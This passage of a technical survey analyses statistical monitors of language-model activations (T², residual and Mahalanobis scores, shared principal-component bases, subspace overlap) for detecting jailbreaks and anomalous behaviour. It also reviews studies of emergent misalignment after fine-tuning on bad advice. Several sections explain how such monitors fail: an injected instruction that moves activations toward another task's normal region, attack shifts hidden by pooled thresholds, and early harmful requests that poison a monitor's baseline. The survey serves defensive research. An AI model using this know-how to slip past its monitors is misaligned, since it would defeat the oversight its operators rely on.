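The full Mahalanobis distance also includes the directions outside the subspace, dividing each squared deviation by its variance. For our activation, this adds 1/0.1 = 10 to the 2.9 from inside the subspace. *Q* leaves out this division, which makes it easy to compute but less sensitive in high dimensions. Suppose the shared subspace has 50 dimensions and the activations vary independently and equally in the other 8,142. A shift along one of those other directions would need to be about 17 standard deviations to raise an average activation to the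 99% threshold for *Q*, because ordinary variation in thousands of directions masks it. Along a direction inside the subspace, about 5 standard deviations would be enough to reach the 99% threshold for *T*². If the variances outside the subspace are unequal, shifts in the directions with the least variance are even harder to detect.

Detectors for language models already use statistics closely related to both of these. *TrajGuard* (2026), which looks for jailbreaks while a model is generating its answer, fits one normal distribution to benign activations and another to malicious ones in a subspace of principal components. It then computes the Mahalanobis distance to each, which is the square root of a T-squared statistic. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) finds the first principal component of activations from safe prompts only, then scores a new prompt by the angle between its activation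 and that component. The squared sine of this angle equals the residual statistic divided by the squared length of the activation, if both are measured from the same origin. Neither detector was designed for a basis shared across tasks, but either could use one.

### Mahalanobis distance with a pooled covariance

Another unlabelled score keeps all the directions and shares the whole covariance matrix. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, applied it to image classifiers, with the classes of image as the groups. They computed a mean *μ*ₜ for each class and one pooled covariance *W*, and scored an image by its distance from the nearest class:

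score = minₜ (*x* − *μ*ₜ)ᵀ*W*⁻¹(*x* − *μ*ₜ)

This rule works on a new image even if its class is unknown. In a test on a network trained to recognise ten kinds of object, the Mahalanobis score distinguished familiar images from photographs of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.939. ODIN, an earlier method based on the classifier's confidence, reached 0.967. Slightly altering each image before scoring it raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC to 0.983, above ODIN's. Combining scores from several layers instead raised it to 0.984, and doing both raised it to 0.991.

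They also describe how to add a class without retraining the network. The method computes the new class's mean and covariance, then averages that covariance into *W* with the same weight as each earlier class. A language-model monitor could add tasks this way, but each addition would change the scores on the old tasks and so might require new thresholds.

The assumption of equal covariances is implausible for these classifiers, and Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, asked why the score works anyway. They split the score by principal component in the same test. The first 9 components, with about 70% of the variance, gave an AUROC of 0.881, while components 10 to 512 gave 0.941, slightly more than all 512 together. But the first 9 components classified the familiar images as accurately as the full set, at 94.1%, while the rest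 reached only 20.5%. A basis of high-variance directions would therefore have kept the information needed for classification and lost much of the information that revealed a foreign image, unless the monitor also computed a residual statistic. When they used a single mean with the total covariance, the AUROC was again 0.939, so the class labels contributed almost nothing to detection.

Researchers have since applied the idea to language. To find unfamiliar inputs to a guard model, *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) computes one mean for safe training examples, one for unsafe examples, and a single covariance matrix for both, then flags any input whose distance from the nearer mean exceeds a threshold. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) instead gives each dataset its own mean and covariance, on the grounds that real data are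 heterogeneous. When a dataset is small, the method pulls its covariance toward a matrix with equal variances in all directions. The score is the distance to the nearest benign dataset minus the distance to the nearest malicious one, so this detector needs examples of attacks.

Even a covariance fitted to a single task may not be enough for a reliable monitor. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* tested detectors on versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B trained to answer correctly when a prompt contained certain names and to use a faulty rule when it contained others. The detectors were fitted to easy, correctly answered questions, then tested on whether they could recognise the faulty rule on harder ones. No detector succeeded across all models and tasks. On Llama, the average AUROCs for tasks other than arithmetic were all below 0.8 and many were close to chance,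 including on two tasks where the model had learned the faulty rule. Each detector was specific to one task, so sharing across tasks can't have caused the failures.

### One basis, different thresholds

Tasks can share a basis exactly and still need very different thresholds. In the three-task example, all the tasks have the same axes, but the variance along axis 4 is 0.1 for tasks A and B and 3 for task C. The 99th percentile of *Q* is 6.63 times this variance, so it is 0.66 for tasks A and B and 19.9 for task C. The table shows the results of using one threshold for all three tasks, assuming equal traffic and normally distributed data.

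| Threshold for *Q* | False alarms on A and B | False alarms on C | Deviation along axis 4 needed for an alarm on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66, set on task A | 1% | 64% | 2.6 standard deviations |
| 14.1, set on all three together | almost none | 3% | 12 standard deviations |
| 19.9, set on task C | almost none | 1% | 14 standard deviations |

The middle row is the most misleading. Its overall false-alarm rate is exactly 1%, but nearly every false alarm comes from task C, and an attack on task A can shift activations by almost 12 standard deviations without being detected.

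*T*² has the same problem, but it raises too few alarms on task C, where the other statistic raises too many. If the monitor divides by the pooled variances and uses the textbook threshold of 11.3, it raises false alarms on about 4% of normal activations from tasks A and B but only 0.1% from task C.

Scaling each statistic separately for each task solves this. If *T*² is computed with each task's own variances, its threshold is the same for every task. Dividing *Q* by the task's average residual, 0.1 or 3, gives every task a threshold of 6.63. This division is exact only because a single direction lies outside the subspace. With thousands of such directions, the distribution of *Q* can differ between tasks in shape as well as scale, so each task needs a threshold set at a percentile of *Q* on its own normal data.

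Estimating a high percentile requires a lot of data. Out of 1,000 independent normal activations, only about ten lie above the 99th percentile, so the false-alarm rate at the estimated threshold is uncertain by about 0.3 percentage points either way. Tokens from the same text are not independent, which makes the uncertainty larger. A shared basis reduces the data needed to find directions, but not the data needed to set a threshold, and tasks that share a basis may still need different thresholds.

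### What common components would add

If tasks share only a subspace, computing *T*² for a new task requires estimating a full covariance matrix within that subspace. With 50 dimensions and 100 independent normal activations, errors in that estimate make the average *T*² of a fresh normal activation about twice what it should be. Setting the threshold on separate normal data can compensate for the inflated average, but the score remains noisy. If the tasks also share axes, as in the CPC model, the new task requires estimating only 50 variances, and the average *T*² is about 2% too high. This is the main practical reason to fit common components rather than just a pooled subspace.

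As of October 2026, however, there appears to be no published monitor that fits CPC to language model activations. The closest work does something else:

- *DecodeShare* (2026) subtracts each task's mean from a language model's activations and computes pooled principal components, to study how the model makes decisions while it produces text.
- Wang, Bhate and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-context principal component analysis*, use a relative of CPC whose axes need not be at right angles. They apply it to language-model representations of the word "human" in scientific and fictional texts from 1800 to 1900, to trace a debate about human nature.
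- Chen and Seghouane (2026), in *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization*, build the Flury–Gautschi algorithm into image classifiers, so that the network learns features with common axes across different kinds of image.

Chen and Seghouane ran into two problems that could also affect a CPC monitor. The computing time for one full round of the algorithm grows with the cube of the number of dimensions, so they compress the features before fitting the axes. They also found that small batches of images give covariance matrices with zero variance in some directions, and they developed a second version that looks for common axes without computing covariances. A monitor could avoid the batch problem by fitting its axes once, on a large stored sample.

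### Industrial plants with several modes

Monitoring a language model across many tasks is similar to monitoring an industrial plant with several normal modes of operation. Engineers have tried using a single PCA model, combining local models, and updating one model as new modes appear.

A single model doesn't need to know the current mode, but it may treat the differences between modes as ordinary variation. In *Multi-PCA based Fault Detection Model Combined with Prior knowledge of HVAC*, Liu and Liu (2019) used data from a central air-conditioning system in Singapore that had three modes, depending on how many chillers and pumps were running and whether people were at work. They simulated a temperature sensor that was wrong by about 1°C. One PCA model for all the modes detected 7% of the 1,032 faulty samples, while separate models for each mode detected 98%. For a fault that developed gradually,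 the figures were 11% and 69%. All the test samples were faulty, so these figures don't measure how often either method would raise false alarms.

The thresholds for the residual statistic in the three local models were 1.04, 1.30 and 0.14. The largest is more than nine times the smallest, so the difference between tasks A and C in our example is plausible. Liu and Liu's method matches each new sample to the closest mode and applies that mode's model and thresholds.

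Choosing one mode outright is risky when a sample could belong to several. In *An improved mixture of probabilistic PCA for nonlinear data-driven process monitoring*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) compute the probability *R*ᵢ that a sample belongs to each local model *i* and average the statistics with these weights:

*T*² = Σ *R*ᵢ*T*ᵢ² and *Q* = Σ *R*ᵢ*Q*ᵢ

Each local model has its own mean, directions and noise level. The method divides the residual by the noise level before averaging, which accounts for differences in scale between modes. Nobody has to specify the current mode.

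But inferring the mode from the sample can hide an attack. In our example, the mean of task C lies 6 units from the mean of task A along axis 4. Suppose an attack on task A moves an activation 4 units in that direction. The activation is now almost 13 standard deviations from task A's mean but only 1.2 from task C's, so a mixture, or a rule that picks the nearest mode, would assign it to task C and classify it as normal. An operator who knew the request belonged to task A would see an obvious anomaly. This could easily happen with a language model, since an instruction hidden in a document might make the model stop summarising and start writing code that would be normal on a coding task.

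Mixtures also need data from every mode in advance. In *Monitoring multimode processes*, Zhang, Zhou and Chen (2020) update a single PCA model whenever a new mode appears, without keeping the old data. Ordinary retraining would choose the directions that best reconstruct the new data. Their method also penalizes moving away from the old directions, with the largest penalties for changes that would most damage the fit to earlier modes. They simulated a process with eight variables, trained on two modes in turn, and recorded the false-alarm rate when the process returned to the first mode or entered a similar new one.

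| Method | Back to the first mode | Similar new mode |
|---|---|---|
| PCA fitted to the second mode only | 44% | not tested |
| PCA updated continuously with recent data | 100% | 100% |
| Gaussian mixture | 23% | 75% |
| Mixture of local PCA models | 2% | 51% |
| PCA with the penalty | 2% | 2% |

The simulation was favourable to sharing, which makes the last row less impressive than it looks. The modes differed only in the means of the underlying variables, not their spreads, so the true covariance matrix never changed. This also makes it unclear why ordinary PCA did so badly, since it had no directions to forget. The method with the penalty had another advantage in the new mode, because it estimated a new mean and variance from a few samples known to be normal, whereas a mixture keeps the means of the modes it was trained on.

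These updating methods require the time of each mode change. *Self-learning sparse PCA for multimode process monitoring*, by Zhang, Zhou and Chen (2021), keeps part of the earlier covariance when it computes *T*², but assumes that the switching time is known and the transition is short. Requests to a language model can switch tasks at any moment, and the first few requests on a new task may be harmful. An attacker who supplied them could shift the mean from which the monitor measures later deviations.

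### Training a probe on the shared coordinates

With labelled examples, engineers can train a probe on the *k* coordinates *y* instead of on the full activation. The probe has a weight vector *a* with *k* entries, and its score is

*a* · *y* + *b* = *a* · *U*ᵀ(*x* − *μ*) + *b* = (*Ua*) · *x* + (*b* − (*Ua*) · *μ*)

The right-hand side is an ordinary linear probe with weights *w* = *Ua* and a different constant. Since *Ua* is a combination of the columns of *U*, the projection only restricts the weights to the shared subspace. Training an ordinary probe on enough labels could have produced the same weights.

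Once *Ua* has been calculated, the projected probe therefore still takes about 16,000 operations to score a token. Calculating the coordinates first takes about 820,000 operations for 50 directions. Each probe then needs only 100 more, so this saves computation only if more than about 50 probes use the same coordinates. The benefit comes in training. With 50 weights to find instead of 8,192, the probe needs fewer labels, and its weights should change less from one labelled sample to another. A fair comparison would be with an ordinary probe trained with a penalty on large weights, which also makes the weights more stable but discourages reliance on low-variance directions without ruling it out.

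*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) uses a projected probe for a different reason. The paper tries to identify which algorithm a language model's internal computations resemble when the model predicts the next item in a sequence. A probe on the full residual stream tends to detect a quantity whether or not the model uses it, so the method first projects activations onto their top principal components. This restriction may be a disadvantage for a monitor, because information about harm can be useful for raising an alarm even if the model doesn't use it.

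A wrong subspace can make a monitor much worse. Suppose harmful requests on task A differ from harmless ones by 1 unit along axis 2 and 0.6 units along axis 4, and both kinds are normally distributed with task A's variances. The best linear probe on all four axes has an AUROC of 0.92. On the three pooled axes, which keep 99% of task A's variance, the best probe has an AUROC of only 0.64. More labels can't raise this figure, because the projection has removed the information needed to do better.

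### How many labels a shared basis saves

The theory of shared linear representations avoids this problem by finding the basis from labels. Besides the work of Du and colleagues, the standard analysis is *Provable Meta-Learning of Linear Representations* by Tripuraneni, Jin and Jordan (2021). It studies the same idealised case, in which each task's weight vector has the form *Ua*ₜ, and also concludes that once *U* is known accurately, the number of labels needed for a new task grows with *k*, not with the width of the activation.

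Tripuraneni, Jin and Jordan also give a simple way to find the subspace. For every labelled example from every earlier task, multiply the matrix *xx*ᵀ by the squared answer *y*², where *y* now means the answer and not the coordinates. Then average these matrices and take the leading *k* eigenvectors. If the inputs are normally distributed with unit variance in every direction, the average works out at

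2*U*(average of *a*ₜ*a*ₜᵀ)*U*ᵀ + a multiple of the identity matrix

so its leading eigenvectors span the subspace that the tasks use for their answers. This works because an input that lies far out along one of those directions tends to produce a large answer and so gets a large weight in the average. A hundred earlier tasks with the same readout would reveal only one direction.

Activations violate the assumption about inputs because their variance differs greatly between directions. Rescaling them with the pooled covariance would make the variances equal on every task only if the tasks' covariances were equal. Du and colleagues avoid this problem by placing a weaker condition on the inputs. However, their guarantee is for the basis that minimises the total squared error over all the earlier tasks, and finding that basis is a harder optimisation problem than computing eigenvectors.

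Monitoring labels cause another difficulty because they are usually binary. If we code them as +1 and −1, every *y*² equals 1, so the average becomes the ordinary second-moment matrix of the inputs and contains no information about the labels. One alternative is to train a separate probe on each earlier task, stack the weight vectors into a matrix, and use its leading singular vectors as the basis. This requires enough labels on each earlier task to train a reliable probe.

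A basis made from principal components needs none of these labels, but the theory's guarantee does not cover it. A new task's readout may lie partly outside the subspace, as in the example where the AUROC fell to 0.64.

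## How can we tell whether two tasks use the same subspace?

To interpret the overlap between two tasks' subspaces, we need a baseline and an estimate of the overlap's sampling error. Suppose an engineer computes the leading principal components of a model's activations on medical questions and on coding requests, and finds that the two subspaces have an overlap of 0.4. Two tasks with identical subspaces could produce this figure if the samples are small. It could also come from two tasks that share only what all text has in common, if the model's variance is concentrated in a few directions.

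### Principal angles and overlap

The overlap of two *k*-dimensional subspaces is the mean squared cosine of their principal angles. These cosines are the singular values of *A*ᵀ*B*, where the columns of *A* and *B* are orthonormal bases for the two subspaces, so the overlap equals the sum of the squared entries of *A*ᵀ*B*, divided by *k*. If we pick a random direction in one subspace and project it onto the other, the overlap is the average share of its squared length that remains. When the subspaces have different dimensions, we divide by the smaller one, so the overlap is 1 if the smaller subspace lies inside the larger.

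The individual angles are worth reporting because the average can hide differences that matter for monitoring. An average overlap of 0.5 between two 32-dimensional subspaces could mean that 16 directions are identical and 16 are at right angles, or that all 32 pairs are 45° apart. In the first case, a probe that uses only the identical directions loses none of its length when we project it onto the other task's subspace. In the second, every probe loses half its squared length.

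Some papers average the cosines without squaring them, so their figures aren't comparable with overlaps. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) computes mean cosines this way for subspaces that a Llama model uses in different tasks, and compares them with those of 1,000 random pairs of 16-dimensional subspaces. For two planes with principal angles of 0° and 60°, the mean cosine is 0.75 and the overlap is 0.625. The relative gap is larger near chance. Random 16-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space have a mean cosine of about 0.05 but an overlap of 0.004.

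### Chance overlap and anisotropy

On average, a random unit vector in *d* dimensions has 1/*d* of its squared length along any given axis, so it has *k*/*d* of it inside any given *k*-dimensional subspace. The expected overlap of two random *k*-dimensional subspaces is therefore also *k*/*d*, which is 0.0078 for 32 dimensions out of 4,096. The standard deviation is about 0.0003, so random pairs almost never reach 0.01.

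But this baseline is only right if every direction is equally likely, and activations are anisotropic: they vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose that 100 of the 4,096 dimensions carry nearly all the variance on every kind of text. If two tasks each used 32 dimensions chosen at random from those 100, their overlap would be about 0.32, which is 41 times the chance value, even though the tasks share nothing beyond the 100 dimensions that all text uses.

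Whitening, which rescales activations so that their variance is the same in every direction, is one way to remove this effect. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, used it to study emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that a model can acquire after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data such as insecure code. They computed the direction that separates activations on misaligned answers from activations on aligned ones in both the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5. Whitening reduced the cosine between the two directions from about 0.80 to 0.31, and the overlap from 0.64 to 0.10. They conclude that the models share something, but less than they would appear to from the cosine before whitening. Whitening also magnifies estimation errors in low-variance directions, so 0.31 may be too low.

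Whether we should remove the effect of anisotropy depends on the purpose of the comparison. In the example with 100 dominant dimensions, a shared basis of those dimensions would describe both tasks well enough to compute T-squared and residual statistics. The high overlap is misleading only if someone takes it as evidence of a special relation between the two tasks.

### Better baselines

Shuffling activations within each task shows how much of the overlap comes from the variances of individual entries. We shuffle each entry's values separately among the task's tokens, then recompute the principal components and the overlap. This preserves each entry's variance but removes the covariances between entries. If a few entries vary far more than the others on every task, the overlap will still be high after shuffling, and only the amount by which the original overlap exceeds it reflects how entries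 vary together. For probe directions, we instead shuffle the harmful and harmless labels within each task and retrain the probes.

Shuffling entries doesn't control for high-variance directions that are spread over many entries. We can control for those with matched-variance subspaces. We draw random vectors from a normal distribution with the covariance of activations on general text, make them orthonormal, and keep the sets that carry about as much of the task's variance as the subspace under test. In the example with 100 dominant dimensions, this raises the baseline from 0.0078 to about 0.32.

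We also need a ceiling, because sampling error keeps the measured overlap below 1 even when the true subspaces are identical. We can estimate it with a split-half test, in which we randomly divide one task's texts into two halves, find the subspace in each half, and measure the overlap between them. The split has to be by text because tokens from the same text resemble one another. The comparison between tasks should use samples the same size as these halves, because larger samples would have a higher ceiling.

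### How far sampling error lowers the overlap

The size of the error is known exactly in an idealised case called the spiked covariance model. All directions have the same noise variance except one, whose variance is 1 + *s* times as large. We estimate that direction as the first principal component of *n* independent samples. When *d* and *n* are both large, with *c* = *d*/*n*, the squared cosine between the estimated and true directions is

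(1 − *c*/*s*²)/(1 + *c*/*s*)

provided that *s* is greater than √*c*. With 4,096 dimensions and 1,024 samples, *c* is 4. A direction with 11 times the noise variance has *s* = 10, so the squared cosine is 0.96/1.4 = 0.69.

If two tasks share exactly this direction, the errors in their two estimates of it are nearly at right angles, because the space has so many dimensions. Each estimate has a squared cosine of 0.69 with the true direction, so the squared cosine between the estimates is about 0.69 × 0.69 = 0.47. The table shows how this figure depends on the sample size.

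| Independent samples per task | Squared cosine with the true direction | Apparent overlap of identical directions |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 1,024 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| 4,096 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 40,960 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

A split-half test with 1,024 samples in each half would also give about 0.47. The engineer could then see that an overlap of 0.47 between tasks is as high as can be measured with this much data. Below the threshold, where *s* is less than √*c*, the estimated direction contains essentially no information about the true one. With 1,024 samples, this happens to any direction with less than three times the noise variance. Two tasks could share hundreds of such directions without any sign of it in their principal components.

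Ishii, Yata and Aoshima (2015), in *Asymptotic properties of the first principal component and equality tests*, study cases with far more dimensions than samples and one dominant component. There, the squared cosine is about

1/(1 + *κ*/((*n* − 1)*λ*))

where *λ* is the variance along the first component and *κ* is the total variance along all the others. In their data on 12,582 genes from 24 patients with one type of leukaemia, the estimates of *λ* and *κ* are 1,256 and 11,326, which puts the squared cosine at about 0.72. They also give a correction. It estimates how much noise has inflated the first component's variance, then lengthens the estimated vector so that its inner product with the true direction approaches 1. The correction requires the square of the first variance to be much larger than the sum of the squares of the others, or of all but a few of them. The spiked example fails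 this condition badly, since the two figures are 121 and 4,095, and activations with many moderately important directions might fail it too.

### Gaps, ties and shrinkage

Individual components are harder to estimate when their variances are close. If two components have variances *λ*₁ and *λ*₂, sampling error rotates the estimates within their plane, and the squared sine of the rotation is on average about

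*λ*₁*λ*₂/(*n*(*λ*₁ − *λ*₂)²)

With 1,000 samples and variances of 10 and 5, the squared sine is 0.002, which is negligible. With variances of 10 and 9, it is 0.09. With variances of 10 and 9.9, the formula gives 9.9, which is impossible because a squared sine cannot exceed 1. In that case, the estimated directions within the plane are practically arbitrary.

The overlap can be misleadingly low when the last component kept and the first one dropped have equal variance, though rotating the axes within the retained subspace doesn't affect it. Suppose a task has variances of 10, 4 and 4 along its three main axes, and we keep *k* = 2 components. If we split the data in half and fit a subspace to each half, both subspaces will contain axis 1 and an arbitrary direction from the plane of the other two. Their overlap will average 0.75, although they come from the same task. It is therefore better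 to choose *k* so that there is a large gap in variance between the last component kept and the first one dropped, or to report the overlap for several values of *k*.

*Does 3D Phenotyping Yield Substantial Insights in the Genetics of the Mouse Mandible Shape?* had this trouble with single axes when it compared covariance matrices from three ways of measuring the same jaws. In one of the matrices, the first two components had swapped places. After allowing for the swap, the leading directions were 18°, 61° and 69° apart. All three angles were significantly smaller than those between random vectors, but 69° corresponds to a squared cosine of only 0.13. Krzanowski's method, which compares whole subspaces, showed much better agreement. The first seven common directions lay within 16° of the subspace from each way of measuring.

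Some significance tests for whether a new task's first component matches a stored direction are also unreliable when the two largest variances are nearly equal. Paindaveine, Remy and Verdebout (2017), in *Testing for Principal Component Directions Under Weak Identifiability*, show that the classical test from 1963 rejects a correct direction far too often when these variances differ by a fraction of about 1/√*n* or less, which is 3% for 1,000 samples. Sampling error makes the variances look further apart than they are, so the test overestimates how precisely the data determine the direction. A newer test, which two of them developed with Marc Hallin, keeps its false-rejection rate at the intended level in these cases.

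Shrinkage, a common remedy for noisy covariance matrices, doesn't solve these problems. The usual form averages the sample covariance with a matrix that has equal variance in all directions. This brings the variances closer together and prevents division by very small numbers, but it doesn't change the estimated directions, so the overlap stays the same.

Shrinking each task's covariance toward the pooled covariance changes the directions and can create the overlap we are trying to measure. Suppose one task has variances of 9, 1 and 6 along three axes, and another has 1, 9 and 6. Their first components are at right angles. The pooled variances are 5, 5 and 6, so if we move each task's variances 80% of the way to the pooled values, both tasks have axis 3 as their first component and the overlap rises from 0 to 1. Hoff's hierarchical model also moves the axes of small groups toward central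 ones, so agreement between its estimates for two small tasks would partly come from the model itself rather than the data.

### Testing for common components

Overlap measures how similar two subspaces are, while a test of common principal components (CPC) checks whether all the axes could be exactly the same across tasks. Flury's test uses the sum that the Flury–Gautschi algorithm minimises, which is zero if one set of axes makes every sample covariance diagonal. If CPC holds and the samples are large, the minimum roughly follows a chi-square distribution with (*T* − 1)*d*(*d* − 1)/2 degrees of freedom, where *T* is the number of tasks. We reject CPC if the minimum is too large for this distribution.

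With enough data, the test will reject its null hypothesis for almost any pair of real tasks. For example, if two ovals each have variances of 9 and 1, and one is rotated by 5° from the other, their long axes still have an overlap of 0.99, which should be good enough for any monitor. If the sample covariances match the true ones, the statistic is about 2.7 with 100 activations per task, below the 5% threshold of 3.84, but about 268 with 10,000 per task. The chi-square threshold is also valid only for independent samples, so counting every token as a separate sample makes rejection even more likely.

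Biologists often test the series of increasingly demanding claims described earlier. *One Problem, Many Solutions*, a study of animal immune systems, describes two ways to do this. The step-up procedure is to start from unrelated matrices and compare each model with the next, more demanding one. The other is to fit every model and choose the one with the lowest Akaike information criterion, a score that falls as the fit improves and includes a penalty of 2 for each quantity estimated.

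These procedures break down when there are more dimensions than samples, because the determinant of each sample covariance is then zero and Flury's statistic requires dividing by it. Tsukuda and Matsuura avoid determinants by estimating

[tr(Σ₁Σ₁Σ₂Σ₂) − tr(Σ₁Σ₂Σ₁Σ₂)]/*d*

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. This quantity is zero if Σ₁Σ₂ = Σ₂Σ₁, the condition for common axes, and positive otherwise. Using one sample covariance twice in the same product would bias the estimate, so they split each task's data into four parts and use a different part for each factor. Their theory assumes normal data and an average squared variance per dimension that stays bounded as the number of dimensions grows. Activations with a few dominant directions fit that assumption poorly. The guarantee that the test will detect a difference also requires the sample size to grow faster than √*d*.

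The more recent *Two-sample tests for principal eigenvalues and eigenvectors in high-dimensional elliptical factor models* (Xu, Wen and Feng, 2026) compares one component at a time. It tests separately whether the *j*th components of two groups have the same direction and whether they account for the same share of the variance. The method divides each observation by its distance from the centre, so extreme values don't dominate. It also subtracts the expected effect of small errors in thousands of minor directions, which would otherwise add up and make identical components look different. But the test needs leading variances that are clearly distinct and grow in proportion to the number of dimensions. It also matches components by rank, so two tasks with the same axes in a different order would count as different.

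David Houle, Jason Mezey and Paul Galpern raised a more basic objection to CPC tests in 2002. They simulated data from known causal factors and found that changing one factor could lead the analysis to classify two otherwise identical datasets as unrelated. For example, task A from earlier has variances of 10, 4, 1 and 0.1. Suppose a task D differs only by one extra source of variation, which affects all four axes equally and adds 1 to every entry of the covariance matrix. This tilts every component, so the two tasks have none in common, and with a large enough sample the step-up procedure would classify them as unrelated. Yet the planes of their two leading components have an overlap of 0.92. Hoff's hierarchical model avoids this all-or-nothing classification.

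Two tasks can also satisfy CPC when their leading subspaces barely overlap, and high dimensions make this more likely. The medical oval and the rotated coding oval satisfy CPC exactly, even though their long axes are at right angles. More generally, two tasks satisfy CPC if their leading subspaces are at right angles and each task has equal variance in all directions outside its own leading subspace, because their covariance matrices then commute (Σ₁Σ₂ = Σ₂Σ₁). Two unrelated 32-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space are close to right angles. If a CPC test finds no difference, the tasks may therefore share all of their leading subspace or almost none of it, and we can tell which only by measuring the overlap.

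### A persona subspace in four domains

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) shows why a large overlap needs the right comparison. Nadaf looks for a subspace that represents what kind of person is speaking and might explain why training a model on bad advice in one field makes it misbehave in others. The model studied is Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any such training, and its activations have 5,120 dimensions.

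For each of 12 prompts in a domain such as medicine, the model first writes an answer under neutral instructions. It then reads this answer twice, once after an instruction describing the writer as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the writer as careful and helpful. The answer is the same both times, so the difference between the two average activations reflects only the instructions. With 24 layers and 12 prompts, this gives 288 difference vectors per domain, and their four leading singular vectors span the domain's persona subspace. Because this subspace comes from contrasts between two conditions, it is closer to a readout than to the high-variance directions of ordinary text.

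Nadaf repeated the procedure with two other contrasts, style (such as formal versus casual writing) and topic. The shared core for each contrast combines the subspaces of its four domains into eight dimensions.

| Contrast | Overlap, medicine and finance | Mean overlap, six pairs of domains | Overlap of its core with the persona core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | 0.51 | 0.51 | 1 |
| Style | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
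| Topic | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| Random subspaces | 0.0008 | 0.0008 | 0.0016 |

The persona subspaces overlap 657 times as much as random ones, but the style subspaces overlap even more, so the persona result isn't decisive. Formal and casual writing differ in much the same way in medicine and in finance, so a style contrast will score high in any pair of domains. An earlier version of the experiment exaggerated the style overlap by using a single pair of style instructions throughout. Nadaf replaced it with 12 pairs to match the variety of the persona instructions, and style still scored higher.

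Nadaf therefore bases the claim that persona is distinct on the last column, which measures containment. If persona were only a kind of style, its core would lie inside the style core and their overlap would be close to 1. The overlap is 0.18, so about 82% of the persona core lies outside the style core. Nadaf had decided beforehand to treat persona as distinct only if this overlap was below 0.30 and the mean overlap between domains was more than twice as large. The mean was 2.8 times as large. The overlap of 0.18 is still more than 100 times chance, so the persona core also has a real stylistic component.

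Sampling error lowers both containment and the overlap between domains. This is a bigger problem for containment, because a low containment supports Nadaf's claim, whereas a low overlap would count against it. With only 12 prompts per domain, a split-half overlap for each core would show how much of the 82% could be noise. The persona subspaces can't be mostly noise, since they agree across domains at 0.51. As Nadaf points out, the result also concerns two particular sets of instructions, and other wordings might separate persona from style differently.

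The study also reports that the shared persona core captures 89% to 94% of each domain's subspace. This result is weaker than it looks because the core is made from those same subspaces. Its eight dimensions would capture at least half of four 4-dimensional subspaces on average, even if the four had nothing in common, so the right baseline is 50%, not the 0.00078 that the paper lists as the chance value.

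Nadaf also tested whether the model's behaviour depends on the persona subspace. Removing it from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace of the same dimension left it at 27.5%. But a random 4-dimensional subspace accounts for only 0.08% of the activations' variance on average, so removing it should change very little. Nadaf acknowledges that the study lacked a control subspace that accounts for as much variance as the persona subspace. Without one, the experiment can't rule out that removing any subspace with that much variance would have had a similar effect.

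## Does activity vary along the same directions on different tasks?

Language models use some of the same directions on different tasks, but these are only a small share of the directions available. The most direct evidence comes from *DecodeShare*, which tested four models with seven or eight billion parameters on eight benchmarks. Between 73 and 124 directions carried noticeable variance on every task, which is 2% to 3% of the width of an activation. The variance was also spread across many directions. In one of these models, it took 1,490 directions to capture 80% of it.

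### Pooling activations from generated text

A language model handles a request in two phases. During prefill, it reads the whole prompt at once. During decoding, it writes the answer one token at a time and looks back at the prompt through stored vectors called the key-value cache. *DecodeShare* finds shared directions in one layer's decoding activations as follows:

1. Take 128 prompts from each task, let the model answer by always choosing the likeliest next token, and store the activation at each step.
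2. Keep the same number of activations from every task, and subtract each task's own mean.
3. Stack all the activations, compute their principal components, and keep enough components for 95% of the variance.
4. For each task, compute the share of its variance along each component, as a fraction of its variance along all the kept components.
5. Call a component shared if this share is at least 0.001 on every task.

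Steps 2 and 3 amount to computing the principal components of the pooled covariance, weighting all tasks equally. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, step 3 keeps 2,989 of the 4,096 components. If a task's variance were equal along all the kept components, each would have a share of 0.00033, so the threshold is about three times the average share.

This criterion is weaker than common principal components (CPC), because a task can have a lot of variance along a direction that isn't one of its own principal components. A T-squared monitor would therefore still need each task's full covariance matrix within the shared subspace.

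### How many directions the tasks share

The table gives the number of shared directions at layer 10. The last two columns come from a broader set of 13 tasks.

| Model | Width | Shared by all 8 tasks | Shared by all 13 tasks | Shared by at least 8 of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3,584 | 73 | 56 | 85 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 4,096 | 109 | 0 | 35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4,096 | 112 | 110 | 143 |
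| Falcon-7B-Instruct | 4,544 | 124 | 122 | 154 |

Three of the models keep most of their shared directions on 13 tasks, but Llama-2-7B-Chat loses all of them. *DecodeShare* notes that one unusual task can leave no directions that pass on every task. But one task can't explain why only 35 directions pass on at least eight of the 13, unless it also changed the directions of the pooled components. The loss is a concern because most of the study's other experiments use Llama-2-7B-Chat.

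Two null tests check whether unrelated tasks could produce such counts. One shuffles the data within each task 2,000 times. The other scrambles the activations with orthogonal transformations 200 times and recomputes the basis each time. With eight tasks, the null counts stayed near zero and never reached the real ones. But these tests only rule out that the tasks' directions are unrelated. The real counts would also exceed the null counts if activations varied mostly along the same directions on all text. A stricter baseline would use the matched-variance subspaces described earlier.

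The number of shared directions also depends heavily on the threshold. Llama-2-7B-Chat has 109 at the usual threshold of 0.001, but 2,353 at 0.0001 and only 1 at 0.01. Engineers can't simply lower the threshold to get a larger basis. At 0.0003, 670 directions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct pass on at least eight of the 13 tasks, but scrambled data give sets at least as large.

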